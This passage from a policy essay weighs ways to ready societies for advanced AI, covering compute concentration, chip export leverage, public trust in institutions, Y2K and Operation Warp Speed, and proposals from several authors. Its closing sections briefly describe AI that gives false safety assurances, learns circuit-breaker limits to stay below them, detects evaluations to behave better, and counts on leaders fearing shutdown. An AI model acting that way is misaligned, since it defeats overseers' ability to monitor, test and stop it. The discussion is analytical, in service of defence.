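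A sensible compromise is to allow release once models with similar abilities are widely available, because another such model adds little danger. For a model with new abilities in hacking or biology, developers would wait until outside testers had examined it and defenders had used it. Governments could quickly adopt this rule for companies they can regulate, but companies elsewhere might still publish a comparable model first.

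#### Competition law

Competition authorities are better at preventing further concentration than at reversing it. Nvidia announced in September 2020 that it would buy Arm, whose chip designs many of its competitors use, and abandoned the purchase in February 2022 after regulators opposed it. Breaking up a company takes much longer. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and almost five years later a judge decided on remedies and declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

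Most competition law concerns prices, quality and innovation, and gives courts little guidance about the danger of a coup. A merger of two AI developers could lower prices by saving compute and still give one company's leaders too much power. Competition law can also obstruct safety work, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, so companies that wanted to slow down together might need an exemption. Authorities should therefore block mergers between leading developers and keep suppliers from favouring one of them, but they should not rely on lawsuits to reduce today's concentration.

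#### Public compute and middle powers

Public compute means chips that a government or university provides to researchers and others who could not otherwise afford them. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025, about two years after the government announced it. It has 5,448 chips of roughly H100 strength, which is about 0.3% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A computer 20 times as large would have about 6%.

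A public computer on this scale cannot compete with the leading developers, but it can run and test their models without their permission. An auditor looking for secret loyalties needs far less compute than the company needed to train the model. Public compute is therefore a good investment for independent oversight but a poor way to break up concentration.

Middle powers, countries with significant resources but without the leading AI companies, could also build more computing capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Stable rules, enforceable contracts and the trust of foreign buyers matter more than cheap electricity. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) modelled 85 countries and found that the cost of producing compute differs between them by only 12–20%,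 because chips cost about the same everywhere. A rich democracy with expensive electricity could therefore host data centres without a severe disadvantage, while an energy-rich country with unreliable courts would struggle to sell compute abroad.

A government does not necessarily control the data centres it hosts. Liu and Turobov distinguish between activities linked to companies based in a country and activities on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. A foreign owner could move its work elsewhere or refuse to serve the host government. A country that wants influence should therefore negotiate guaranteed access and inspection rights before it approves construction, while the owner still needs the country's land and electricity.

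Chip supply offers middle powers more leverage. Forethought expects the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, because advanced chip factories and lithography machines take so long to build. It suggests that allies such as Germany and Japan build factories for the most advanced chips. TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024, so new factories may come too late if AI progress stays fast.

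Countries that already control bottlenecks in the chip supply can act sooner. They could agree on conditions for future exports, such as inspections of large data centres and a ban on secret training runs. This would take months or years of negotiation but no new construction. Withholding chips would be useful whether or not alignment succeeds, because it can restrain an ambitious government and slow the growth of AI that nobody can control. It would do little about chips already in use, and each country would have to resist American and Chinese pressure to make an exception.

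## Keeping institutions trusted and worth trusting

An inspector's report that a data centre is hosting no secret training run reassures other countries only if they believe it. Outbreak warnings, election results and orders to disconnect a hospital's network also depend on being believed. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) defines trust as the willingness to rely on somebody without checking or controlling what they do. Trustworthiness is whether the person or institution being relied on would behave well. Surveys measure only trust, so a government that deceives its citizens skilfully can score as well as an honest one.

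### Trust in government, other people, AI companies and shared facts

Gallup's *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports record lows in Americans' trust in their government to handle domestic and international problems, and in their trust in each of its three branches. In another survey, 27% of Americans said they trusted the federal government, which would place the United States 31st of 39 countries, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*. Across the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, an average of 40% of people trust their government, while 43% have low or no trust (OECD's *Drivers of trust over time*, 2026).

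People distinguish between "the government" and its parts. In most OECD countries, they trust the police, courts, local government and civil service more than the national government. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports that more Americans have a favourable than an unfavourable view of eight of 12 federal agencies, and that they especially like the National Park Service, the National Weather Service and the Postal Service. People may therefore be more likely to trust an emergency warning from an agency than one from the president.

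Surveys usually measure trust in other people by asking whether most people can be trusted. This trust can rise even when trust in government falls. In an experiment described in *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis*, Trump voters who read bad news about America's handling of the pandemic came to trust the government less and other people more.

AI companies start with very little public trust. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these companies' leaders, and 86% wanted to make the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. On a question close to the two-case test, more people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

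Distrust of big technology companies crosses party lines (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). Trust in politicians on AI is also low. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that only 31% of adults approve of how President Trump is dealing with AI, and 39% trust neither party to handle it well. Americans most trust independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI (Navigator Research, 2026, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*).

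People also need to share some sources of fact with their opponents. A survey by AP-NORC (2026) and the data organisation USAFacts found that only 37% of Americans think it is easy to know whether information is true. Before the midterm elections, about a third trusted the government's certification of the results strongly, a third moderately, and a third little or not at all. A close result in an election full of convincing fakes would have made it much harder for that last third to accept the outcome.

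### What COVID-19 showed about trust

The best-known evidence that trust matters in an emergency comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland et al., 2022) compared how many people caught the virus, and what share of them died, in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It used estimates corrected for under-reporting and adjusted them for conditions that governments can't quickly change, such as season, altitude and national income for infections, and mainly age for deaths.

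Next, they tested 28 other features of each country, one at a time. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, 28 tests would produce one or two false findings by chance, so they divided the threshold by 28, to about 0.0018.

Countries with more trust in government, and especially more trust between people, had fewer infections. Among richer countries, those with more trust also had higher vaccination rates. Less corruption also went with fewer infections, though the link was weaker. Neither pandemic preparedness scores nor the measures of state capacity, government effectiveness and state fragility, had a meaningful link with infections or with the death rate among the infected. Trust had no link with that death rate either, which makes sense if trust works mainly by persuading people to take precautions.

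Bollyky and colleagues estimated how infections would have changed if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust, which about a quarter of countries match or exceed. If trust caused the differences in infections, Danish levels of trust in government would have reduced global infections by 12.9% (plausible range 5.7–17.8%), and Danish levels of trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3% (24.3–51.4%). About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained even with both kinds of trust included.

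The "if" matters because trust and infections could be correlated without trust affecting infections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in ten fairly equal countries 60% of people trust others and 300 in every 1,000 catch the virus, while in ten unequal countries the figures are 30% and 500. Trust and infections would be perfectly correlated even if crowded housing caused all the extra infections. Raising trust in the unequal countries to 60% would then prevent none of those extra infections. This is a realistic worry because, in the real data, low trust between people was closely correlated with income inequality and corruption, and the researchers did not test these features together.

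Causation could also run the other way, because some of the trust surveys took place as late as 2021, when people had already seen how their government and neighbours were coping. Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design the study to identify causes.

### Later studies

Several later studies support the link with trust between people. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023) compared American states, which share a national government and had access to the same vaccines. In the average state, about 40% of residents trusted other people. A state 10 percentage points above this average had 12.9% fewer deaths, after adjustment for age and illness. Poverty had a larger association, with 23.3% more deaths for a typical step up in a state's poverty rate. The paper also tested trust in the federal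 government, which does not appear among the significant associations it reports.

*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* describes a similar pattern using surveys from 2002 to 2018. Because the surveys predate the pandemic, its course could not have affected people's answers, but inequality or poverty could still explain the result. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, compared mainly advanced countries and found fewer deaths in those with more trust of either kind, and little sign that authoritarian countries did better than trusting ones.

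Studies of individuals find weaker effects. Devine and colleagues combined 67 studies, with nearly 1.5 million observations, and found that political trust correlated at about 0.1 with following the rules and with vaccination. If half of people followed the rules, a correlation of that size would mean that about 55% of the more trusting half did so, compared with 45% of the less trusting half. The link with conspiracy beliefs was stronger, at −0.23. Most of these studies relied on what people said about their own behaviour.

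*Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* is an exception. It found that among Germany's 16 states, higher trust in institutions went with lower excess mortality in the first year but with larger increases afterwards. Sixteen states are too few to settle much, but the reversal is a reason not to draw firm conclusions from one period.

The finding that preparedness scores made no difference has held up less well. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among large EU countries and Britain, better-prepared countries had higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52) but lower ones by July 2021 (−0.55). *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* offers one explanation, that prepared countries count their dead more fully. After correction for missing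 data and age, a score 10 points higher was associated with about 10% fewer deaths at 300 days, though the plausible range ran from no effect to about 20% fewer.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, also found fewer excess deaths in better-prepared countries in 2020 and 2021. But the link weakened when they compared rich countries only with each other and emerging economies only with each other, so the preparedness scores may largely measure wealth. It would still be a mistake to use the 2022 study to justify cutting laboratories or stockpiles to pay for trust-building.

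### Why trust should depend on the institution

The effect of trust depends on what the trusted person says. In the American studies that Devine and colleagues reviewed, people who trusted President Trump were less likely to follow public health rules or get vaccinated and more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Trust in other institutions generally had the opposite effect. High trust can also make a government complacent. Devine and colleagues cite research suggesting that some governments with trusting citizens relied longer on voluntary advice, and that this led to more deaths.

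Trust also doesn't reliably follow performance. AP-NORC found that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. The agencies may have changed in those two years, but a change in their reliability can't by itself explain both the rise and the fall.

An invented example illustrates what a society should want instead. In the example, an authority issues 100 warnings. The public gains 1 point by acting on a sound warning and loses 3 by acting on a false one. The table compares three kinds of public when most of the warnings are sound and when most are false.

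| Public | 80 sound, 20 false | 20 sound, 80 false |
|---|---|---|
| Believes every warning | 20 | −220 |
| Believes no warning | 0 | 0 |
| Believes 90% of sound warnings and 20% of false ones | 60 | −30 |

The third public does best when the authority is mostly honest, and loses far less than the first when it isn't. To tell true claims from false ones this well, people need auditors, courts and journalists who can check claims, and a record of how earlier warnings turned out. A campaign that only urged people to trust the authority would make them more like the first public.

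If a leader misuses aligned AI, blind public trust removes much of the remaining resistance. The leader could use obedient AI to fabricate evidence of a foreign attack and then invoke emergency powers, and a public that never questioned official evidence would comply. Forethought lists AI distorting society's collective reasoning among the challenges an intelligence explosion would bring.

If AI is misaligned, even honest officials can mislead people. A minister who relies on an AI adviser may sincerely repeat its false assurance that another system is safe. The minister's good reputation would then make the error more dangerous. This is another reason for officials to have models from several companies and some staff who can work without AI.

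Distrust also causes problems, even when it is reasonable. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI warned of weaknesses in encryption without naming the algorithms. Organisations had to decide whether to act on the word of two companies in an industry whose leaders most Americans distrust. Confirmation from Britain's cybersecurity agency gave them a second source, which is a better remedy than asking them to trust the companies more.

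### AI-made political advertising

The 2026 US midterms were the first American elections with heavy spending on AI-made advertising. Nieman Lab, citing the journalism institute Poynter, reported that campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, up from around $60,000 in 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90% of the 2026 ads.

Fortune reported that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% did not disclose it. Some used AI in place of stock footage, which does not mislead anyone about a candidate. Others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. A count of undisclosed videos therefore overstates the number of deceptive ones, and neither the count nor the spending measures how many votes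 changed.

Fakes can also help politicians deny real events. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found that politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologised. These denials worked against written reports but not against video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before convincing fake video was common, so such denials may now work against video too.

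### Tested ways to improve trust and shared facts

Researchers have tested several remedies, but few of the tests measured trust in institutions directly.

| Intervention | Measured effect | Duration | Use at national scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context notes on social media | 46% fewer reposts once a note appears, about 12% fewer over a post's whole life | While the note is attached | Already in use, but slow and patchy |
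| AI conversations about conspiracy theories | Belief falls by about 20% | At least two months | Cheap, if believers agree to take part |
| Citizens' assemblies | In one, the share of participants who thought democracy was working well rose from 30% to 60% | Uncertain | Depends on people who were not there |
| Labels on AI-made content | Belief in a headline falls by about 3 points, even if it is true | Tested only immediately | Technically feasible, with mixed benefits |
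| Prompt disclosure of bad news | Somewhat more trust, but less willingness to be vaccinated | Tested only immediately | Feasible and cheap |

#### Context notes

On the social network X, users can write notes that correct or explain a post. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful, so one political side cannot impose its own corrections. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that did not, and found that notes reduced sharing by 46% after they appeared but by only 12% over a post's whole life. This implies that about three quarters of the sharing would normally happen before a note appears, so faster notes would help more than better-written ones. Roughly nine in ten proposed notes never appear, often because too few people from both sides have rated them, and notes on the most divisive subjects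 are the least likely to appear. Notes are a useful check on particular claims, but nobody has shown that they increase trust in government.

#### Conversations with AI

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, which would take somebody from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and about a quarter of participants ended up below the midpoint. The effect had not faded after two months, which is unusually long for an experiment of this kind.

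Participants had agreed to talk to the AI and had been paid to do so. If only 5% of a country's believers took part, average belief would fall by just 1%. Persuasive AI can also mislead people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A government that paid for a national service like this would have to let outsiders check the service's answers, or it could become a very effective propaganda tool.

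#### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together a cross-section of the public, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence and recommend a policy. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) finds that people who feel they have a say in what government does are much more likely to trust it, but that only 31% of people in OECD countries feel this way. This is one reason to expect assemblies to build trust.

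The 30% and 60% in the table come from America in One Room, a gathering of about 500 voters in 2019. That is a large change, but giving 50 million adults the same experience would take 100,000 such gatherings. To have a broad effect, an assembly therefore has to influence people who only hear about it. Ramon van der Does and Vincent Jacquet reviewed 60 studies of such wider and longer-term effects and judged most of the evidence tentative. Assemblies are better suited to particular decisions that neither party could credibly settle alone, such as what emergency powers a government should have over AI. A government that holds an assembly and then ignores its recommendations may lose trust.

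#### Provenance labels

Provenance labels record where a picture or video came from and how it was edited. K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain media with and without these labels. The labels made people more suspicious of deceptive media, but when a label was incomplete or invalid, people sometimes disbelieved honest media too.

Simple "AI-generated" labels have a similar fault. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that these labels lowered belief in both true and false headlines, about a third as much as the label "false" did. People who make malicious fakes will also leave the label off. Labels therefore work best when trusted sources use them to prove that their own material is real. For example, an election office could sign every video it publishes and tell voters to ignore any unsigned ones.

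#### Prompt disclosure

Estonian planners want officials to tell the public the truth first in a cyberattack, and the House of Lords National Resilience Committee believes that honesty about threats would earn people's trust. The evidence partly supports them. In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it than vague reassurance did, but increased their trust in the health authorities. But those drawbacks were nobody's fault, and news of a government's own failure can reduce trust, as it did among Trump voters in the pandemic experiment.

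An official considering whether to hide a failure should compare the effect of admitting it with the risk of later exposure. Experiments on companies fairly consistently find that those that reveal their own problems keep more credibility than those exposed by others. If admitting a failure lowers trust by 5 points and exposure lowers it by 20, admitting it is better whenever the chance of exposure is above 25%. Officials who are confident they won't be caught would still gain by hiding the failure, which is why mandatory incident reports and independent auditors matter.

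### Whether trust can rise within a few years

Trust in national government can fall quickly, as it did in Greece, from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025 (ot.gr, 2026). It can also recover. The OECD reports that average trust across OECD countries fell between 2021 and 2023 but has since steadied, and that trust improved substantially in about half of the countries where it had fallen. But nobody has shown that a deliberate programme caused any of these recoveries.

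Crises raise trust only briefly. In Britain it rose when the first lockdown began in March 2020 and was back to its earlier level by October. In the United States, the share of people who trust the federal government fell from about four in five in 1964 to one in five in 2020, and it has mostly stayed between 20% and 25% since 2007, according to *In Whom Do We Trust?* Trust between people probably changes even more slowly, if it depends on inequality and corruption. A government with three years to prepare for transformative AI should not count on raising either kind of trust to Danish levels.

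Trust in a particular institution is easier to change, though what works on a small scale may not work on a larger one. In New Haven, Connecticut, a single friendly visit from a police officer improved residents' opinion of the police for at least three weeks. But larger community policing programmes tested in six countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America did not increase trust, partly because police forces gave the work too few staff and moved officers elsewhere.

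Governments can also make better use of trust that already exists. During the Ebola epidemic, Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day and look for infected people, and in Sierra Leone local liaison teams increased acceptance of vaccine trials. Devine and colleagues found that vaccination was more strongly linked to trust in health authorities (0.18) than to trust in government (0.07), so a health agency is probably a better messenger for a vaccine than a prime minister. Recruiting such messengers takes months, and before the emergency they need to have a relationship with the people they serve.

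For most countries, the realistic aim over the next few years is to protect general trust from avoidable losses while building a few institutions that people have good reason to believe. An independent body that assesses AI is a sensible candidate, since Americans already prefer experts outside government and industry. It would need its own access to models, secure funding and a duty to publish its mistakes. If it began publishing monthly forecasts now, within two years people would have 24 of them to compare with events, a record that a body set up during an emergency would lack.

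## Comparing which conditions can be improved in time

A government that pays for an independent body to assess AI cannot spend the same money on respirators or on help for software maintainers. One way to compare such options is to multiply four estimates:

score = size of the problem × share solved per unit of money × chance of being ready in time × share that later AI would not have done anyway

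The size is the value of a complete solution, averaged over the aligned and misaligned cases and weighted by the probability of each. The share solved per unit of money measures tractability, and the unit can be any amount, such as $100 million, as long as it is the same for every option. The chance of being ready depends on the lead time and on when the threat arrives. The last estimate lowers the score of work that better AI would soon do anyway, such as searching for drugs by hand.

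| Option (invented numbers) | Size | Share solved by $100 million | Chance of being ready | Share later AI would not have done | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.112 |
| B | 20 | 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.054 |
| B with a shorter lead time | 20 | 1% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.126 |

The first $100 million buys equally valuable work on either problem, since 2% of 10 and 1% of 20 are both 0.2. A scores twice as high because it is much more likely to be ready. B would score higher than A if its chance of being ready rose above about 62%.

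Paying for speed can therefore be worthwhile. Suppose spending a fifth of B's money on permits and advance contracts raised its chance of being ready from 0.3 to 0.7. The rest of the money would solve only 0.8% of the problem, but the score would still rise from 0.054 to about 0.101.

Scores also fall as funding grows, because the first grants usually pay for the easiest work. If the fifth $100 million solved only 0.5% of A's problem, A would score 0.028 for that money, and B would be the better use of it despite its long lead time. This is the main reason to look for neglected problems, which have so far received little money and effort.

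The formula leaves out harm, so anyone using it has to subtract the expected harm separately. If B had a 5% chance of causing damage worth 1, its best score would fall from 0.126 to 0.076, well below A's.

Small differences between scores mean very little. If each of the four estimates could be off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of 16 in either direction. The formula is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about. They may agree on how bad a pandemic would be, for example, and disagree only about whether a factory could open in time.

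### The five conditions compared

The ratings below are rough judgements for wealthy democracies.

| Condition | Lead time | Evidence of effect | Political resistance | Neglectedness | Risk of backfiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | Days to months for patches and backups; years for memory-safe code | Strong for memory-safe code; mixed for fast patching | Low, mostly about cost | Low at large companies; high among volunteer maintainers and small utilities | Moderate, since hurried patches can cause outages |
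| Pandemic defence | Weeks for air filters; months for respirators; years for ventilation | Strong in laboratories; weaker in everyday use | Low for stockpiles; higher for vaccines and compulsory screening | High between pandemics | Low |
| State capacity | One to six months for hotlines and drills; about two years for evaluators backed by law | Mostly indirect | Low for drills; high for licences | High for AI emergency plans; lower for model testing | Low for drills; high for surveillance powers |
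| Distribution of compute | Weeks to months for internal checks; many years for break-ups and chip plants | Thin, since nobody has yet attempted a coup with AI | High, because powerful companies and governments would lose control | Moderate: much debate, few working safeguards | High if dangerous models spread; low for shared authority over one model |
| Institutional trust | Months for local messengers; about two years for a track record; longer for general trust | Good for a few narrow measures; weak for general trust | Moderate, since officials would have to publish their failures | Moderate: many surveys, few trials | Moderate, since a dishonest government could exploit trust |

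Measures that improve the same condition often differ more from each other than the conditions do. A drill for responding to a stolen model and a new surveillance power would both add to state capacity, yet they have almost opposite ratings. A funder should therefore score individual measures rather than conditions.

Pandemic defence has the best combination of ratings, mainly because respirators and filters also work against natural outbreaks and are hard to misuse. Drills may be better value for the first few million dollars, but no government could usefully spend a billion on them. It makes sense to pay for such cheap measures first, then spend larger sums on work that can use the money well.

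The share of the work that later AI would do anyway matters most for software. Suppose better AI would find 90% of the remaining flaws but do only 20% of the work of installing fixes on old hospital machines. On this factor, money spent on installing fixes would then count eight times as much as money spent on finding flaws.

Political resistance makes a condition less likely to be improved in time. The effect is largest for compute, because breaking up a company or persuading a superpower to accept limits could take too long. An army can require several AI suppliers in its next contract without waiting for either.

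Neglectedness can be misleading, because people may neglect a problem for a reason that money will not remove. Landlords, for example, have little reason to install air filters. A grant that buys filters for schools avoids this obstacle, but a grant for another report on the benefits of clean air probably doesn't.

### Two programmes with deadlines

Many computers in the 1990s stored years as two digits, so they might have treated the year 2000 as 1900. Their owners feared that banks, payrolls and power stations would fail, and had to finish the repairs by a fixed deadline.

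The US federal government spent four years and $8.5 billion on this problem, known as Y2K, and the whole country spent about $100 billion, according to Government Executive's *Leadership emerges as Y2K's lesson learned* (2000). John Koskinen, who led the American effort, put worldwide spending at $200 billion in Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999), while Slate later gave a range of $300–500 billion.

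Few serious computer failures occurred when the year 2000 began. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) attributes this to steady oversight by both parties, strong leadership, and regular reports on each agency's progress. A presidential council also worked with states, private companies and other countries. None of these measures needed new technology, and a government could copy all of them for AI.

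The estimated cost of the federal government's repairs rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999, and $1.2 billion of that increase came in the last three months, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999). If option A exceeded its budget by the same factor, its score would drop from 0.112 to about 0.03.

It is still unclear how much of the Y2K spending was necessary. *Y2K Aftermath*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, judges that it was justified, although hearings in late 1999 had already shown that chips built into machinery failed much less often than predicted. Slate points out that the committee avoided looking deeply into whether the money was well spent. A House subcommittee also decided that the federal money had not been wasted, but Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reports that it based this on companies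 having spent heavily too. Many companies may have been responding to the same alarming forecasts.

Countries that prepared less for Y2K provide a rough comparison. In an informal World Bank survey from June 1998, cited by GAO, only 18 of 127 countries had a national Y2K programme, though about half gave no conclusive answer. Most of the world still avoided disaster. By Koskinen's figures, the United States spent as much as all other countries combined. The Senate committee says the country had a quarter of the world's computer assets, so it spent about three times as much as the rest of the world relative to the assets it had.

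That suggests some of the American work was unnecessary, but the comparison is imperfect. The other countries had 18 months after the survey to catch up, many depended less on computers, and they could install software that American companies had already corrected. Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said organisations abroad had hidden failures out of embarrassment, Deseret News reported.

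People who prevent an AI emergency will face the same doubts about whether it would have happened. They can reduce these doubts by keeping evidence. For example, a security team could copy a few unrepaired systems into an isolated network, attack them, and record how many fail.

The American government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 and wanted the first doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021, with no assurance that any vaccine would work. The programme spent about $18 billion on vaccines, and regulators authorised one on 11 December 2020.

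The programme backed six vaccines that used three different technologies. If each had an independent 50% chance of succeeding in time, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been 98%. If vaccines that shared a technology succeeded or failed together, the chance would still have been 87.5%. Three of the six had American authorisation by the end of February 2021.

Manufacturers also began making doses while the trials were still running. They would normally wait for the results, because doses of a failed vaccine are worthless. The government accepted the risk of that loss to save months. It could prepare for AI the same way, by ordering respirators or reserving factory space before anyone knows whether an attack will come.

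Warp Speed also relied on earlier work, since scientists had been studying messenger RNA and related coronaviruses for years. Its weakest part was the final step, giving the injections. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 2.8 million had received a dose by then. State health departments had to organise the injections and had received little extra money to do it. Software patches have a similar problem when hospitals have nobody free to install them.

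Neither programme faced an intelligent opponent. A hacker with AI can look for whatever the defenders left unfinished, so repairing 95% of systems may achieve much less than it did in 1999. Nobody knows the deadline for AI, which makes it harder to keep politicians interested. Regular public reports and agreed triggers for emergency action could partly replace a known deadline.

### Who favours which work

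Todd looks for work that people with different views of AI would consider helpful or at least harmless, then asks which of it is most neglected relative to the good it could do. Pandemic defence, which he calls unusually tractable, suits this method well because people who think AI takeover is a fantasy can still want better protection against a virus.

Todd's list of 11 priorities still begins with research on alignment and on controlling misaligned systems, rather than with pandemics, because developers will use the next generation of AI to build and align the one after it. He also wants governments to plan a slowdown now, so that they can carry it out when there is political support. He doubts that an indefinite pause is feasible or even desirable, but thinks an extra year at the start of an intelligence explosion could reduce the risks significantly.

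MacAskill and Moorhouse think general improvements in decision-making are especially promising because they help with many problems, including unforeseen ones. Their proposals in Forethought's paper include AI tools that check arguments as people make them, AI forecasters, and AI tutors for politicians. If $100 million solved 0.5% of each of eight problems of size 10, it would be worth 0.4 before the last two factors, compared with 0.2 if it solved 2% of one such problem.

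It would be very difficult to confirm that a tutor for politicians had solved 0.5% of any problem. A reckless leader could also use better advice to pursue reckless aims more effectively. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly answer this by proposing to help responsible people gain influence, but political opponents will disagree about who those people are. The case is strongest for specific tools whose results others can check, such as a forecasting system with a public record.

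RAND's Brian Jackson (2026) appeals to national and commercial self-interest in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He argues that AI accidents may become routine because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems already too complex to understand fully. He cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. In such a world, he argues, countries should care about AI's benefits net of the losses from accidents.

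For example, suppose one country gains 100 a year from advanced AI but loses 40 a year to accidents. Another starts two years later with the same yearly gain but loses only 10 a year. Six years after the first country starts, both have a net gain of 360, and from then on the second country is ahead.

Jackson's argument could reduce political resistance because it gives people who neither fear a catastrophe nor want to slow down a reason to prepare. But his scenarios are hypothetical and concern futures between great abundance and human extinction. If the first country to build very advanced AI could quickly dominate the rest, the second country would not get its six years.

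Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, favour resilience over restricting who can have powerful models, partly because they expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to take decades, since organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They also argue that restrictions are hard to enforce and make society more fragile by leaving it dependent on a few companies. They would put defences closer to the harm, for instance in the email filters that catch fraudulent messages.

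If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the speed of change, the case for better email filters still holds, but their case against restrictions is weaker. A temporary restriction like Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a head start, could then help with the work they want done.

AI safety researchers are also giving resilience more attention. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) adds societal resilience to the three existing areas of risk assessment, safer development and control, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunctions have shown prevention to be insufficient. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, which is good evidence that expert opinion has changed but little evidence about which measures work. Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so preparing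 for failures doesn't excuse developers from trying to prevent them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would prioritize an international ban on developing superintelligence, with close monitoring of powerful chips. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, and that people would not survive to learn from the first failure. If they are right, respirators and software patches would do almost nothing to solve the largest problem.

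A halt would also depend on societal conditions. Governments would need to know where the chips are, employ inspectors who understand what they find, and trust inspections in other countries. Even people who think a halt is the only solution therefore have good reason to support some work on state capacity and compute, though much less reason to pay for indoor air filters.

Some people put alignment first without wanting a halt, because an aligned AI could help with pandemics and software flaws, whereas protections such as better respirators would not help align an AI. This is a good reason to give alignment a large share of the money, but not all of it, because some dangers will arrive before such an AI does.

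### Whether resilience is easier than alignment

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) claims that resilience is more tractable than alignment, which is technically uncertain, or a pause, which is politically contentious. Engineers could start now on safeguards that rely on physical and mathematical limits, as RAND's Vermeer and Heitzenrater proposed. For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their permission to operate, and power stations could keep manual shutdown controls that hacking could not bypass.

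Gruetzemacher also wants societies to be able to survive their own emergency measures. Stopping a rogue AI might mean shutting down communications networks or, in the worst case, the electricity supply. Leaders would hesitate to order a shutdown if people would starve as a result. Reserves of food and medicine would make a shutdown less harmful, and might deter an AI that was relying on leaders being too afraid to order one.

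Gruetzemacher supports the claim with argument but gives no measurements of cost or effect. Some of what he describes also sounds hard, since experts would have to list every condition that keeps recovery possible, secure each one, and probably keep updating the list. He concedes that this would take significant resources, that it is unclear which organisation could manage it, and that many measures might have little effect unless countries adopted them worldwide.

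Gruetzemacher's example of food is particularly weak support for the claim. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he writes that no state has acted on their findings. If governments have ignored advice this practical, the politics of resilience may be harder than he suggests.

Gruetzemacher is more convincing about "circuit breakers", which automatically disconnect AI systems when their activity passes a set limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall. Companies and regulators already know how to run such mechanisms. He recommends them mainly for accidents, such as AI agents interacting too quickly for people to follow. An AI trying to escape control might learn the limit and stay below it.

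Resilience is usually easier to check than alignment. An inspector can count respirators or ask a hospital to restore its records from a backup. Testing a model's goals is harder because the model may detect the test and behave better than usual. Bengio and colleagues want researchers to address this problem with more reliable evaluations.

A reliable alignment method may be hard to discover but easy to spread. If researchers found one, a developer could apply it once and every new copy of the model would benefit. People already know how to do much of the work on resilience, but they have to repeat it in thousands of places. Each respirator protects one worker, and thousands of hospitals, councils and water companies have to maintain their own backups.

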